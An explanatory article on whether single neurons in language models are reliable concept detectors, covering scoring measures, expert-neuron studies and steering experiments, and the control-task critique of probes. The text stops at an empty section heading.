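# Are individual neurons in language models reliable concept detectors? Control tasks and the criticism of "expert neuron" labels

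## What it means to say that a neuron detects a concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It computes a very large number of intermediate values to make each prediction, and interpretability research tries to work out what those values mean. One simple approach is to take a single value, called a neuron, and label it as a detector of a concept, such as French or football. If accurate, such labels would be useful. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, list uses that include controlling bias in a model's output and removing neurons that a task does not need. But researchers use "detects" in several senses, and a neuron that detects a concept in one sense may not detect it in another.

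### Where a neuron sits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each token carries a vector (a list of numbers) up the stack, and every block adds something to it. A block has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP as

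MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

Here x is the token's vector, W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, and g is a non-linear function applied to each coordinate separately. The neurons are the coordinates of g(x W_in). For each token, neuron u takes the dot product of x with its column of input weights in W_in and applies g to get one number, its activation. The block then multiplies that activation by the neuron's row of output weights in W_out and adds the result to the token's vector.

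Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers produced by separate sets of input weights. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) defines a neuron in such a model as one coordinate of SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), where SiLU is a smooth non-linear function and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Each block of that model has 18,944 neurons. Gated neurons can take large positive or negative values, which matters for scoring.

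Without g, one could rotate the middle layer and undo the rotation in W_out without changing the model's output, so the choice of axes would be arbitrary and there would be little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. This no longer works when g acts on each coordinate separately, so Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely to be independently meaningful. That is a reason to study individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee what one will find.

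Authors also differ on what they count as a neuron. Sajjad and colleagues include any single dimension of any component's output. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, examined 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, including outputs of the attention layers; only 184,320 of these belong to the wide middle layer of the MLPs. This choice affected the results when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used coordinates from the middle of the MLP instead of its output.

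### From tokens to one number per sentence

An activation belongs to a token, but a concept such as chess usually belongs to a whole sentence. Researchers therefore combine a sentence's activations into one number, which is called pooling. For example, the sentence "His bishop pinned the knight", with one token per word, could have the invented activations 0.1, 2.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2. Max pooling keeps the highest value, 2.8, mean pooling takes the average, 0.9, and last-token pooling keeps the final value, 1.2.

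Each rule favours a different sort of neuron. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the last token in a left-to-right model can serve as a summary because it draws on all the tokens before it, while max pooling picks up a signal present in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers. Max pooling also tends to miss a neuron that marks a concept with strongly negative activations.

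No single pooling rule is best in every case. In that study's tests on company-related topics, last-token pooling did best for environmental content and max pooling did best for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found max pooling worse than last-token pooling in all six of its comparisons. Both studies tested combinations of many neurons, so their results may not carry over to single neurons. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 18 pooling rules with everything else held constant. A neuron's score is always relative to a pooling rule, and *FearCaut-Qwen* requires one fixed rule per ranking because differences in token position would otherwise be mistaken for differences in content.

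Pooling also loses information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that averaging a neuron's activations over French sentences cannot show whether it detects French or only French nouns.

### Scoring a neuron without training anything

Scoring a neuron requires a concept set, which contains positive examples that include the concept and negative examples that do not. Suau and colleagues treat each neuron as a ready-made classifier. They run the sentences through the model, pool the neuron's activations across the tokens of each sentence, sort the sentences by the pooled value, and check how consistently the positive examples rank above the negative ones. They call neurons that score above a chosen threshold experts. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) still ranks sentences by activation, using the value at the last token.

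Suppose the concept is chess, and one neuron gives these (invented) pooled activations:

| Rank | Sentence | Activation | About chess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She gave up her rook to save the queen | 3.1 | yes |
| 2 | His bishop pinned the knight | 2.8 | yes |
| 3 | The bishop blessed the new chapel | 2.2 | no |
| 4 | A pawn that far forward is dangerous | 1.9 | yes |
| 5 | The queen opened parliament | 1.1 | no |
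| 6 | The grandmaster offered a draw | 0.7 | yes |
| 7 | The ferry leaves at noon | 0.4 | no |
| 8 | Prices rose again in March | 0.2 | no |

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of sentences labelled correctly when every sentence above a chosen cut-off is labelled "chess" and the rest "not chess". With a cut-off of 1.5, three of the four sentences above it are about chess and three of the four below it are not, so accuracy is 6/8, or 0.75. Precision is the share of sentences above the cut-off that are about chess, here 3/4. Recall is the share of all chess sentences that lie above the cut-off, also 3/4.

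Raising the cut-off to 2.5 increases precision to 1 but reduces recall to 1/2. Lowering it to 0.5 reduces precision to 4/6 but increases recall to 1. Accuracy is 0.75 at all three cut-offs, so it doesn't reflect this difference, which could matter a lot to somebody who wants to use the neuron.

Researchers also have to choose the cut-off. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, use the neuron's mean activation on training data and measure accuracy on separate data. (The mean in the table is 1.55, which splits the sentences the same way as 1.5.) They take the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, because a neuron whose activation reliably falls when a property is present is as informative as one whose activation reliably rises.

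Average precision (AP) avoids the choice by covering every cut-off. Go down the ranking, note the precision each time a positive turns up, and average those values. The chess sentences sit at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, so

AP = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6) / 4 ≈ 0.854

This is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also expresses this area as the expected precision when the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen positive example.

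The other common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of negatives above the line. AUROC equals the probability that a random positive gets a higher value than a random negative, as Sameni (2025) shows in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. The table holds 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The four chess sentences get higher values than 4, 4, 3 and 2 negatives, so AUROC is 13/16, about 0.81. A neuron that ranks every positive below every negative gets 0, and is just as useful as one that gets 1. For that reason, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which scores neurons in models of protein sequences, substitutes 1 − AUROC when a neuron's activations are mostly negative.

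AP and AUROC have different chance levels. A neuron unrelated to the concept has an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the share of positives in the test set. For AP, the baseline is the share of positives, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. It is 0.5 for a balanced set but about 0.09 with ten negatives for each positive. If the chess set had three copies of every negative, the same neuron's AUROC would stay at 0.81, but its AP would fall from 0.854 to 0.725. An AP figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of positives.

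Both scores also depend only on the order of the activations, so dividing every activation in the table by a thousand would change neither. A neuron can therefore get a perfect score from differences in activation too small to noticeably affect the rest of the model.

### Probes, and how they differ from a single neuron

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. A typical linear probe uses all the neurons in a layer. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a cut-off.

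Gurnee and colleagues connect the two approaches with sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, and they vary k from 256 down to 1. At k = 1, the probe has one weight and one constant. Multiplying by a positive weight and adding a constant does not change the ranking, so a one-neuron probe with a positive weight has the same AP and AUROC as the raw neuron.

A whole-layer probe can find information that no single neuron carries. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female soccer players, which a model might well build from one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe that used all three neurons would detect the feature much better than a probe that used only one. So low scores for every individual neuron in a layer are poor evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

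A probe's thousands of adjustable weights make it more powerful than a single neuron, but they may also let it memorise its training examples. Control tasks address this concern by keeping the inputs the same and making the labels random. A single neuron has no weights to adjust, but a researcher who uses the labels to pick the best neuron out of several hundred thousand is partly fitting the detector to those labels, as training does with a probe.

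### Four claims in one word

When somebody calls the neuron in the table a chess detector, they may mean any of these:

- The neuron scores well on this concept set.
- It responds to chess, and not to something that goes with chess.
- The model uses it when it deals with chess.
- It is the one place where the model holds the concept of chess.

The dispute over expert neurons is about whether the first of these supports the others. Once the sentences, the pooling rule and the measure are fixed, calculating the score is arithmetic, so there is little to dispute about it.

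The chess neuron's five highest-ranked sentences are the ones that contain the name of a chess piece, including those about the chapel and parliament. The sentence about the grandmaster, which names no piece, comes sixth. If the label were "names a chess piece", the same eight activations would give an AP of exactly 1. That label is probably the better description, but we can see this only because the negatives include a bishop and a queen who have nothing to do with chess. If those two sentences were replaced with ones like the ferry sentence, with similar activations, the AP for chess would also be 1. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with politicians. A neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians if the negatives are random tokens, and so will a neuron for anything political if the negatives are the names of other people.

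A high ranking doesn't show that the model uses the neuron, because the ranking doesn't take the model's output into account. Belinkov makes the same point about probes: a good score shows that activations correlate with a property, but not that the property plays a part in the model's predictions. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets three conditions for part of a model to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A high AP is evidence only for the first condition.

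The condition about error is contested, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its criteria. The condition still shows that whether an activation counts as a mistake depends on the neuron's label. The 2.2 for the bishop in the chapel is a mistake if the neuron stands for chess, but not if it stands for the names of chess pieces.

Evidence that a model uses a neuron is quite different from a ranking. Arora and colleagues chose a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for its large estimated effect on the answers to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", not for how well it sorts texts. By rescaling its activation while the model was answering, they could make the top answer switch from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions.

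Even a neuron that the model uses may be one of many that represent a concept. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which each learn a single concept by themselves, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. Scoring neurons one at a time cannot show which kind a high-scoring neuron is, because other neurons may carry the same information. One neuron can also respond to many concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that identified compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly on their test data, but in a much larger body of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

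## The case that expert neurons are real

Researchers who call neurons experts usually base their case on more than classification scores. They claim that a language model, in learning to predict text, acquires neurons that register whether a concept is present, and that the model relies on those neurons when it generates text. If so, some neurons should separate texts by concept without being trained to, and forcing those neurons to be active should bring the concept into the model's output. Evidence supports both predictions, but most of it concerns groups of high-scoring neurons rather than individual ones.

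### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example comes from a recurrent network, a type of model that reads text one step at a time and keeps a running summary. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained such a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The summary had 4,096 units, and the training used no sentiment labels. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units' final values to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and noticed that one unit stood out.

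A cut-off on that one unit correctly labelled 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated reviews, which made the reviews favourable or unfavourable respectively. They showed this second result with printed samples but did not measure it, and some of the unfavourable reviews included praise.

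Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the same model and trained their own copy. The copy also developed a strongly predictive sentiment neuron, with the sign reversed, so the original was not a fluke. But a classifier retrained without the sentiment neuron was just as accurate. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, accuracy was 91.76% with every neuron, 91.87% without the sentiment neuron, and 88.52% with the sentiment neuron alone. They also tested 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone.

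So the information was not nearly all in one neuron. That neuron was still unusual, since it took about a hundred ordinary ones to match it, although Donnelly and Roegiest found other single neurons that came close. They also deleted the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so the deletion doesn't show whether the model used the neuron to write reviews.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found a weakness in taking the units' values at the end of the text, as both they and Radford and colleagues had done. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test example, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that averaged values over the whole text stayed at about 89%. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of their unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is somewhat different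 from a judgment of the whole review.

### A search over every unit

Researchers found the sentiment neuron more or less by accident. In 2020, Suau and colleagues searched for such neurons systematically. They were inspired by work in image recognition, where researchers had found individual filters that responded to particular objects, even though nobody had labelled those objects in training.

To put concepts in a form that a computer could score, they built 1,641 concept sets from OneSec, a collection of sentences in which one keyword is tagged with its dictionary sense. Each set has 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones. In 1,344 of the sets, the negatives lack the keyword. In the other 297, which proved harder, they contain it in another sense.

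They then computed every unit's AP on every set, using max pooling, and ranked the units for each concept. For GPT-2 Large, which has 414,720 units, this comes to about 680 million scores.

Suau and colleagues expected the search to succeed because "given the large search space, certain classifiers will perform well on specific concepts". They reasoned that a large model has learned so much that, for many concepts, one of its units should already detect the concept, so it makes sense to look for that unit. A critic could object to the same reasoning, because a search of that size will also favour units that score well by luck.

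Suau and colleagues say that a model has acquired a concept if at least one unit's average precision (AP) reaches a chosen threshold, γ. In RoBERTa-Large, a transformer that fills in missing words, the best unit scored above 0.90 for almost all of the 1,344 easier concepts. With γ at 0.95, most of these concepts had fewer than 50 passing units, and the median was 7 out of 221,184, though a lower threshold would give larger groups. They concluded that transformers dedicate very specific groups of neurons to different concepts.

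I think the location of the passing units is better evidence than their small number, because chance would not obviously concentrate them in one kind of layer.

In GPT-2 Large, the wide middle layer of the MLP acquired about 3.5 times as many concepts as the wide layer of the attention part, although it has only a third more units. It acquired more than ten times as many as the narrow output layer of either part, with four times the units. If units passed by luck alone, the counts should be roughly proportional to the number of units. The argument from the non-linear function also favours the middle MLP layer.

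Related concepts also shared units. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept, then divided the number of units in both concepts' sets by the number in at least one. For "chair" in the sense of furniture, the closest concepts were "table" (0.46), "bed" (0.36) and "cup" (0.34). For "chair" in the sense of a professorship, they included "fellow" (0.37) and "director" (0.30). Two random selections of 1% would score about 0.005. The ranking therefore reflects something about meaning or topic, though sentences about chairs and tables also share much of their vocabulary.

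### Expert counts and model performance

If expert neurons are part of what a model has learned, better models should have experts for more concepts. Suau and colleagues tested this with a measure they named concept expertise, the share of concepts a model has acquired:

X_γ = (number of concepts whose best unit has AP ≥ γ) / (number of concepts)

The number of expert neurons in a model correlated with its published results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a test of question answering. The average squared correlation (r²) was 0.833, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly, compared with 0.408 for model size. The average r² between one test and the others was 0.826, so the number of experts predicted a model's result on a test about as well as its results on other tests did.

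That high correlation comes from very few models, five for GLUE and four for SQuAD. Suau and colleagues also chose γ to make the correlation as high as possible, which gave 0.997 for the easier concepts and 0.985 for the harder ones. They checked the choice by randomly splitting the tests into two groups, and γ hardly changed. But both groups contained the same models, so the check could not show whether the result would hold for new models.

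Within the GPT-2 family, the share of concepts acquired at those thresholds does grow with model size, from 1.7% in Small to 3.5% in Medium and 12.9% in Large. Larger models also have more units to search, which by itself would raise the best score somewhat.

### Forcing the experts on

The argument that persuades many people is about what happens when somebody switches the experts on. Suau and colleagues start from an identity in probability. For a text x and a concept c,

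p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) p(x)

Here p(x) is how plausible the text is as language, and p(c | x) is how strongly it shows the concept. A generator needs both to write about birds. Earlier methods used an additional network to supply p(c | x). Suau and colleagues proposed that the model's expert units already supply it, and that it can be increased manually. To do this, the researchers set each of the K units with the highest AP to the value it typically takes on sentences that contain the concept, regardless of the input.

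One test used GPT-2 Large with the opening "Once upon a time" and the concept "bird". With 40 units forced, the continuation contained no birds. With 60, it mentioned house sparrows, and with 80 it described ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". At 200 units, 0.048% of the total, the text broke down into repetitions of the word "bird". This fits the formula, which predicts that p(c | x) gradually overwhelms p(x) as more units are forced. However, the evidence is a handful of examples, with no comparison against other units.

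In a follow-up, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) gave GPT-2 Medium 1,037 sentence openings about people in various occupations and counted how often it continued with "she" or "her" and with "he" or "his". They then forced expert units for "woman" or "man" until the two sets of pronouns were equally likely. This took a median of about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". Openings on which the model was more biased at the start generally needed more units.

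To test the ranking, they forced different groups of 30 units after "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that". In both cases, the 30 units with the highest AP had the largest effect, ahead of ten random groups of 30. The effect mostly shrank further down the ranking, but it rose again for units 121 to 150 in one test and 91 to 120 in the other. So AP is a useful but imperfect guide to which units affect the output.

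Suau and colleagues also reported that forcing the top units on could introduce a concept, but setting them to zero did not remove it. This complicates a simple reading of "expert", because if the model represented the concept only in those units, switching them off should have removed it.

Removal went better with toxic language. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, scored neurons on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, and turned each one down in proportion to its score. They used AUROC in place of AP because of its fixed chance level. A neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 has its output multiplied by

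α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron at chance keeps its full output, one with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect toxicity detector has its output set to zero. In Mistral-7B, this scaling cut the toxicity score of generated text from 0.380 to 0.173. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 6.24 to 6.96. Human raters also found the treated models' text about half as toxic on average.

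The important control used a simpler version of the intervention, which halves the output of a chosen set of neurons. In MPT-7B, applying it to high-scoring neurons reduced toxicity by up to 2.3 times, while applying it to random neurons left toxicity almost unchanged and only made the model worse at predicting text. That difference is hard to explain if the scores are noise.

The experiment supports the ranking as a whole. The proportional method adjusts every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, and there are so many of these that setting them all to zero in MPT-7B raised perplexity above 1,000. Many of them may be only slightly better than chance. Together, many weak signals could produce the same drop in toxicity even if no single neuron deserved the label "toxicity detector".

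### Languages, everyday concepts and personality

Other groups have since applied the method to very different concepts. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. They collected 500 texts per language, treated one language as positive and the other five as negative, and ranked neurons by AP. They averaged activations over the text instead of taking the maximum, as the original method does, because they wanted neurons that stay active throughout. They also departed from it by keeping the 1,000 neurons with the lowest AP as well as the 1,000 with the highest, reasoning that a neuron whose output reliably drops for French is also specific to French.

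They then fixed these neurons at their median values for the target language and had the model generate 100 texts without a prompt. The table shows the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No intervention | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

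The effects are very large for the first two models. XGLM went from no German texts to 95 in 100. The bottom neurons clearly matter too. In BLOOM, intervening on the top 1,000 neurons for Chinese produced one Chinese text in 100, while intervening on the bottom 1,000 produced 89. A search that keeps only neurons with high AP scores would have missed the bottom ones. Llama 2 was much harder to steer, and French rose only from 2% to 7%. This could be because its training data was about 90% English, or because 2,000 neurons are a far smaller share of its 1.36 million than of XGLM's 221,184.

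Kojima and colleagues also stress that the sets for any two languages have less than 5% of their neurons in common. But sets of neurons with no connection to language would also overlap little. In XGLM 564M, the 2,000-neuron sets for any two languages share between 21 and 93 neurons, while two random sets of that size would share about 18. The low overlap is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the argument depends on the steering results.

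There are other ways besides steering to check whether a set of experts is meaningful. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether the sets are stable and whether they match human judgements. They got their sentences by prompting language models for stories and facts about each concept. They later renamed the approach ExpertLens.

To test stability, they repeated the search in GPT-2 eight times with different random samples of sentences, and with sentences from three different generators. The expert sets overlapped by about 0.8, where 1 means identical, so for these concepts the experts are not an accident of which sentences were sampled. A larger negative set lowered the overlap somewhat at high thresholds. One explanation they offer is that a larger negative set contains more sentences that touch on the concept, since a sentence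 about cats may also mention dogs.

They then tested Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. For 1,000 pairs of words, they compared the overlap between the two words' sets of expert neurons with people's ratings of how related the words are. The rank correlation was 0.70 in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.79 in the 12-billion-parameter one, while agreement between humans is 0.84. The usual method, comparing the model's vectors for the two words, reached 0.25 at best. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because each expert set drew on 400 sentences about the concept and each vector came from a single word.

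The snapshots provide a control. At the first training step, when the model had learned almost nothing, the same search over the same number of neurons gave no significant correlation with human ratings. The correlation appeared as training went on, so the expert sets capture something the model learned rather than something the search created.

In a second test, of hierarchy, Fedzechkina and colleagues took the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" and measured how many were also experts for "animal". In Pythia 12B, 42% were. Across ten such groups, the share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. They compared these results with two shuffled baselines. Matching "animal" with four unrelated words gave under 1%, and matching it with four words from another group, such as items of clothing, gave 8%. Neither baseline exceeded 15% in any group.

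These baselines show that two arbitrary expert sets would not overlap this much. They do not separate a hierarchy of concepts from shared vocabulary, since stories about dogs and horses are likely to contain the word "animal". The main results also use a lenient threshold. The best match with human ratings came from counting every neuron with an AP above 0.5 as an expert, while chance AP is about 0.29 with 400 positives and 1,000 negatives. Stricter thresholds gave a worse match, mainly in the smaller models, where few neurons passed. Here too, the information seems to lie in patterns across many neurons.

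More recently, *Psychological Concept Neurons* applied the approach to personality, using the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, each belonging to one of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. In Llama 3 8B, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait cluster in two bands of layers, 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, and the sets for different traits overlap far less than random sets would. But the scoring makes low overlap likely, because statements about every other trait serve as negatives, and a neuron whose activation is highest on extraversion statements can't also have its highest activation on agreeableness statements. Twelve positive statements per trait are also very few for a search over several hundred thousand neurons. Forcing the neurons shifted a probe's reading of the trait more reliably than it shifted the model's answers.

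### Single neurons under closer inspection

The best evidence for individual neurons comes from outside this line of work. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models for more than 100 features of text. With k = 1, each probe uses a single neuron. They tested the probes on text not used to choose the neuron, to avoid crediting a neuron that fit the training examples by chance. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

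They suspected that the features most likely to have dedicated neurons were what they call context features, which describe an entire passage, such as its being in French. These features matter for predicting nearly every token, so interference from other signals would harm many predictions. They found neurons that seemed dedicated to French, to code in the programming language Go, and to US patent documents.

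They then recorded the neurons' activations on every token, rather than averaging over passages, to check that the French neuron did not just detect French nouns. They also compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron was active on it only in Go code. This is stronger evidence than a high F1 score from the probe, because the word is the same each time and cannot explain the difference.

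Finally, they fixed each neuron at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Predictions worsened mainly in the neuron's own context and barely changed in others. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on French text by 8% on average, a large effect for one neuron out of about 12,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was 0.2%. A larger model evidently does not depend on any one such neuron for French, even if the neuron's activity tracks French very well.

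Gurnee and colleagues were careful about the labels. Their probes picked out neurons for particular kinds of athlete, but on a wider set of tokens, some of these neurons responded to everything about the sport. The supposed hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet by raw count, titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which had been too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

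Even the French neuron responds to French names in text that is not French, and many of the code neurons stop activating inside comments. The researchers thought that these neurons probably had a single meaning, but warned that this is extremely difficult to prove. For the French neuron, one would have to define what counts as French, then search billions of tokens for rare things that also activate the neuron, including in kinds of text where nobody would expect French.

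## The case that a high score is not enough: control tasks and selectivity

Critics of neuron labels object that a high score depends on the model but also on the classifier that reads the activations, on how the researcher picked the neurons, and on the examples in the test set.

The criticism started with probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked what it shows when a probe predicts a property such as part of speech with high accuracy. The model's activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples, using the activations only to tell one word from another. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, because a large enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from activations that still identify the input.

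### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the probe on a second task, whose labels are random and therefore cannot be something the language model has learned. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. For each word type (each distinct word, as opposed to each occurrence of it), draw a random tag from the tags of the real task.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training text and the test text.
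3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the new tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Here are five words with invented draws:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | noun |
| pawn | noun or verb | determiner |
| the | determiner | verb |
| bishop | noun | noun |
| moved | verb | pronoun |

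The real tag of "pawn" is verb in "They pawn the bishop" and noun in "The pawn moved", so a probe needs some information about context to get both right. The control tag is "determiner" in both sentences. Grammar doesn't help predict it, so a probe can score well on new text only by recognising the word and recalling its tag from training.

Suppose probes A and B each tag 94 of 100 test words correctly on the real task, but on the control task A gets 90 right and B gets 60. Their selectivities are 4 and 34 points. Probe A can evidently memorize arbitrary tags for almost all the words, so it could have reached 94 by memorizing each word's usual tag. Probe B can memorize much less, so its 94 is better evidence that the activations mark parts of speech. Selectivity only compares scores on two tasks, so these results don't show that B got 60 of its 94 correct answers by memorizing.

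Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that always guessing the most common tag would score about equally well on both tasks. They also gave each word a single random tag, used every time the word occurred. If every occurrence had its own random tag, a probe could memorise the training text and still score at chance on new text, so the comparison would not measure how well it memorises words. With one tag per word, the highest possible score is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

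Their other task was to find each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. A fixed position would make no sense across sentences of different lengths, so they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

### Results for linear and MLP probes

Hewitt and Liang took activations from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, on a standard corpus of parsed English. They compared simple probes with MLP probes, small neural networks that here had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The simple probe for parts of speech was linear. The one for dependencies was bilinear, meaning it compared the activations for two words through a single matrix of weights.

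| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the linear and MLP probes were almost equally accurate, but the MLP also got 92.8% of the random tags right. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of them right, so using a simple probe does not rule out memorising. On dependencies, the MLP did slightly better on the random rules than on English grammar.

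Most of the MLP's capacity was unnecessary. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, it still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and units during training, is the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. The MLP was more accurate than the bilinear probe on dependencies, which suggested to Hewitt and Liang that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. They therefore did not conclude that the most selective probe is always preferable.

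Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and knowing the word is a good guide to its tag. A network with the same kind of layers but random weights, which had learned nothing about context, reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6. Judged on accuracy alone, the trained second layer would seem to add almost nothing to random weights.

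### From probes to neurons

The worry about memorising hardly applies to a single neuron with a cut-off, but it does apply when a researcher uses a trained probe to choose neurons, or trains a new probe on the chosen neurons to show how good they are. Many studies of neurons do both.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a linear probe on the outputs of all of a model's layers at once, with a penalty that keeps the weights of unhelpful neurons small. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, then retrained the probe on the top of the ranking, adding neurons until its accuracy was within half a point of the full probe's. They computed selectivity for both probes. These are their results for BERT, a transformer with 9,984 neurons by their count:

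| Task | Top neurons used | Accuracy, all neurons (%) | Accuracy, top neurons (%) | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Phrase chunks | 1,000 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 16.3 | 29.2 |
| Syntactic categories | 1,500 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 7.3 | 15.1 |

Durrani and colleagues interpret the rise in selectivity as a sign that the smaller probes memorise less and that their method of selecting neurons works. The figures support the first claim better than the second. A probe with 4% of the inputs has 4% of the weights, so it should memorise less whichever neurons it uses. The researchers also chose the 400 neurons using the real labels, then used the same 400 for the control task with random labels. A fair control would select neurons separately using the random labels.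 This matters a great deal for expert neurons, because the method consists entirely of selecting neurons. The equivalent check is to repeat the search with random labels and count how many neurons pass.

They also compared the top-ranked neurons with random ones by setting all but 20% of the full probe's inputs to zero, leaving the probe itself unchanged. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90.2% with the top fifth of neurons, 28.5% with a random fifth and 16.9% with the bottom fifth, so the ranking clearly worked. For syntactic categories, which describe each word's role in the sentence in detail, the figures were 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%. For the same categories in a transformer version of ELMo, they were 71.3%, 68.2% and 67.1%, so the ranking made hardly any difference.

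Durrani and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because information about a complex task is so widely spread that almost any large group of neurons has some of it. That is probably right, and it is also the critics' point. If a random fifth of the neurons gives 71%, we learn little about the top fifth in particular from its score of 75%.

### How a good probe hides a bad ranking

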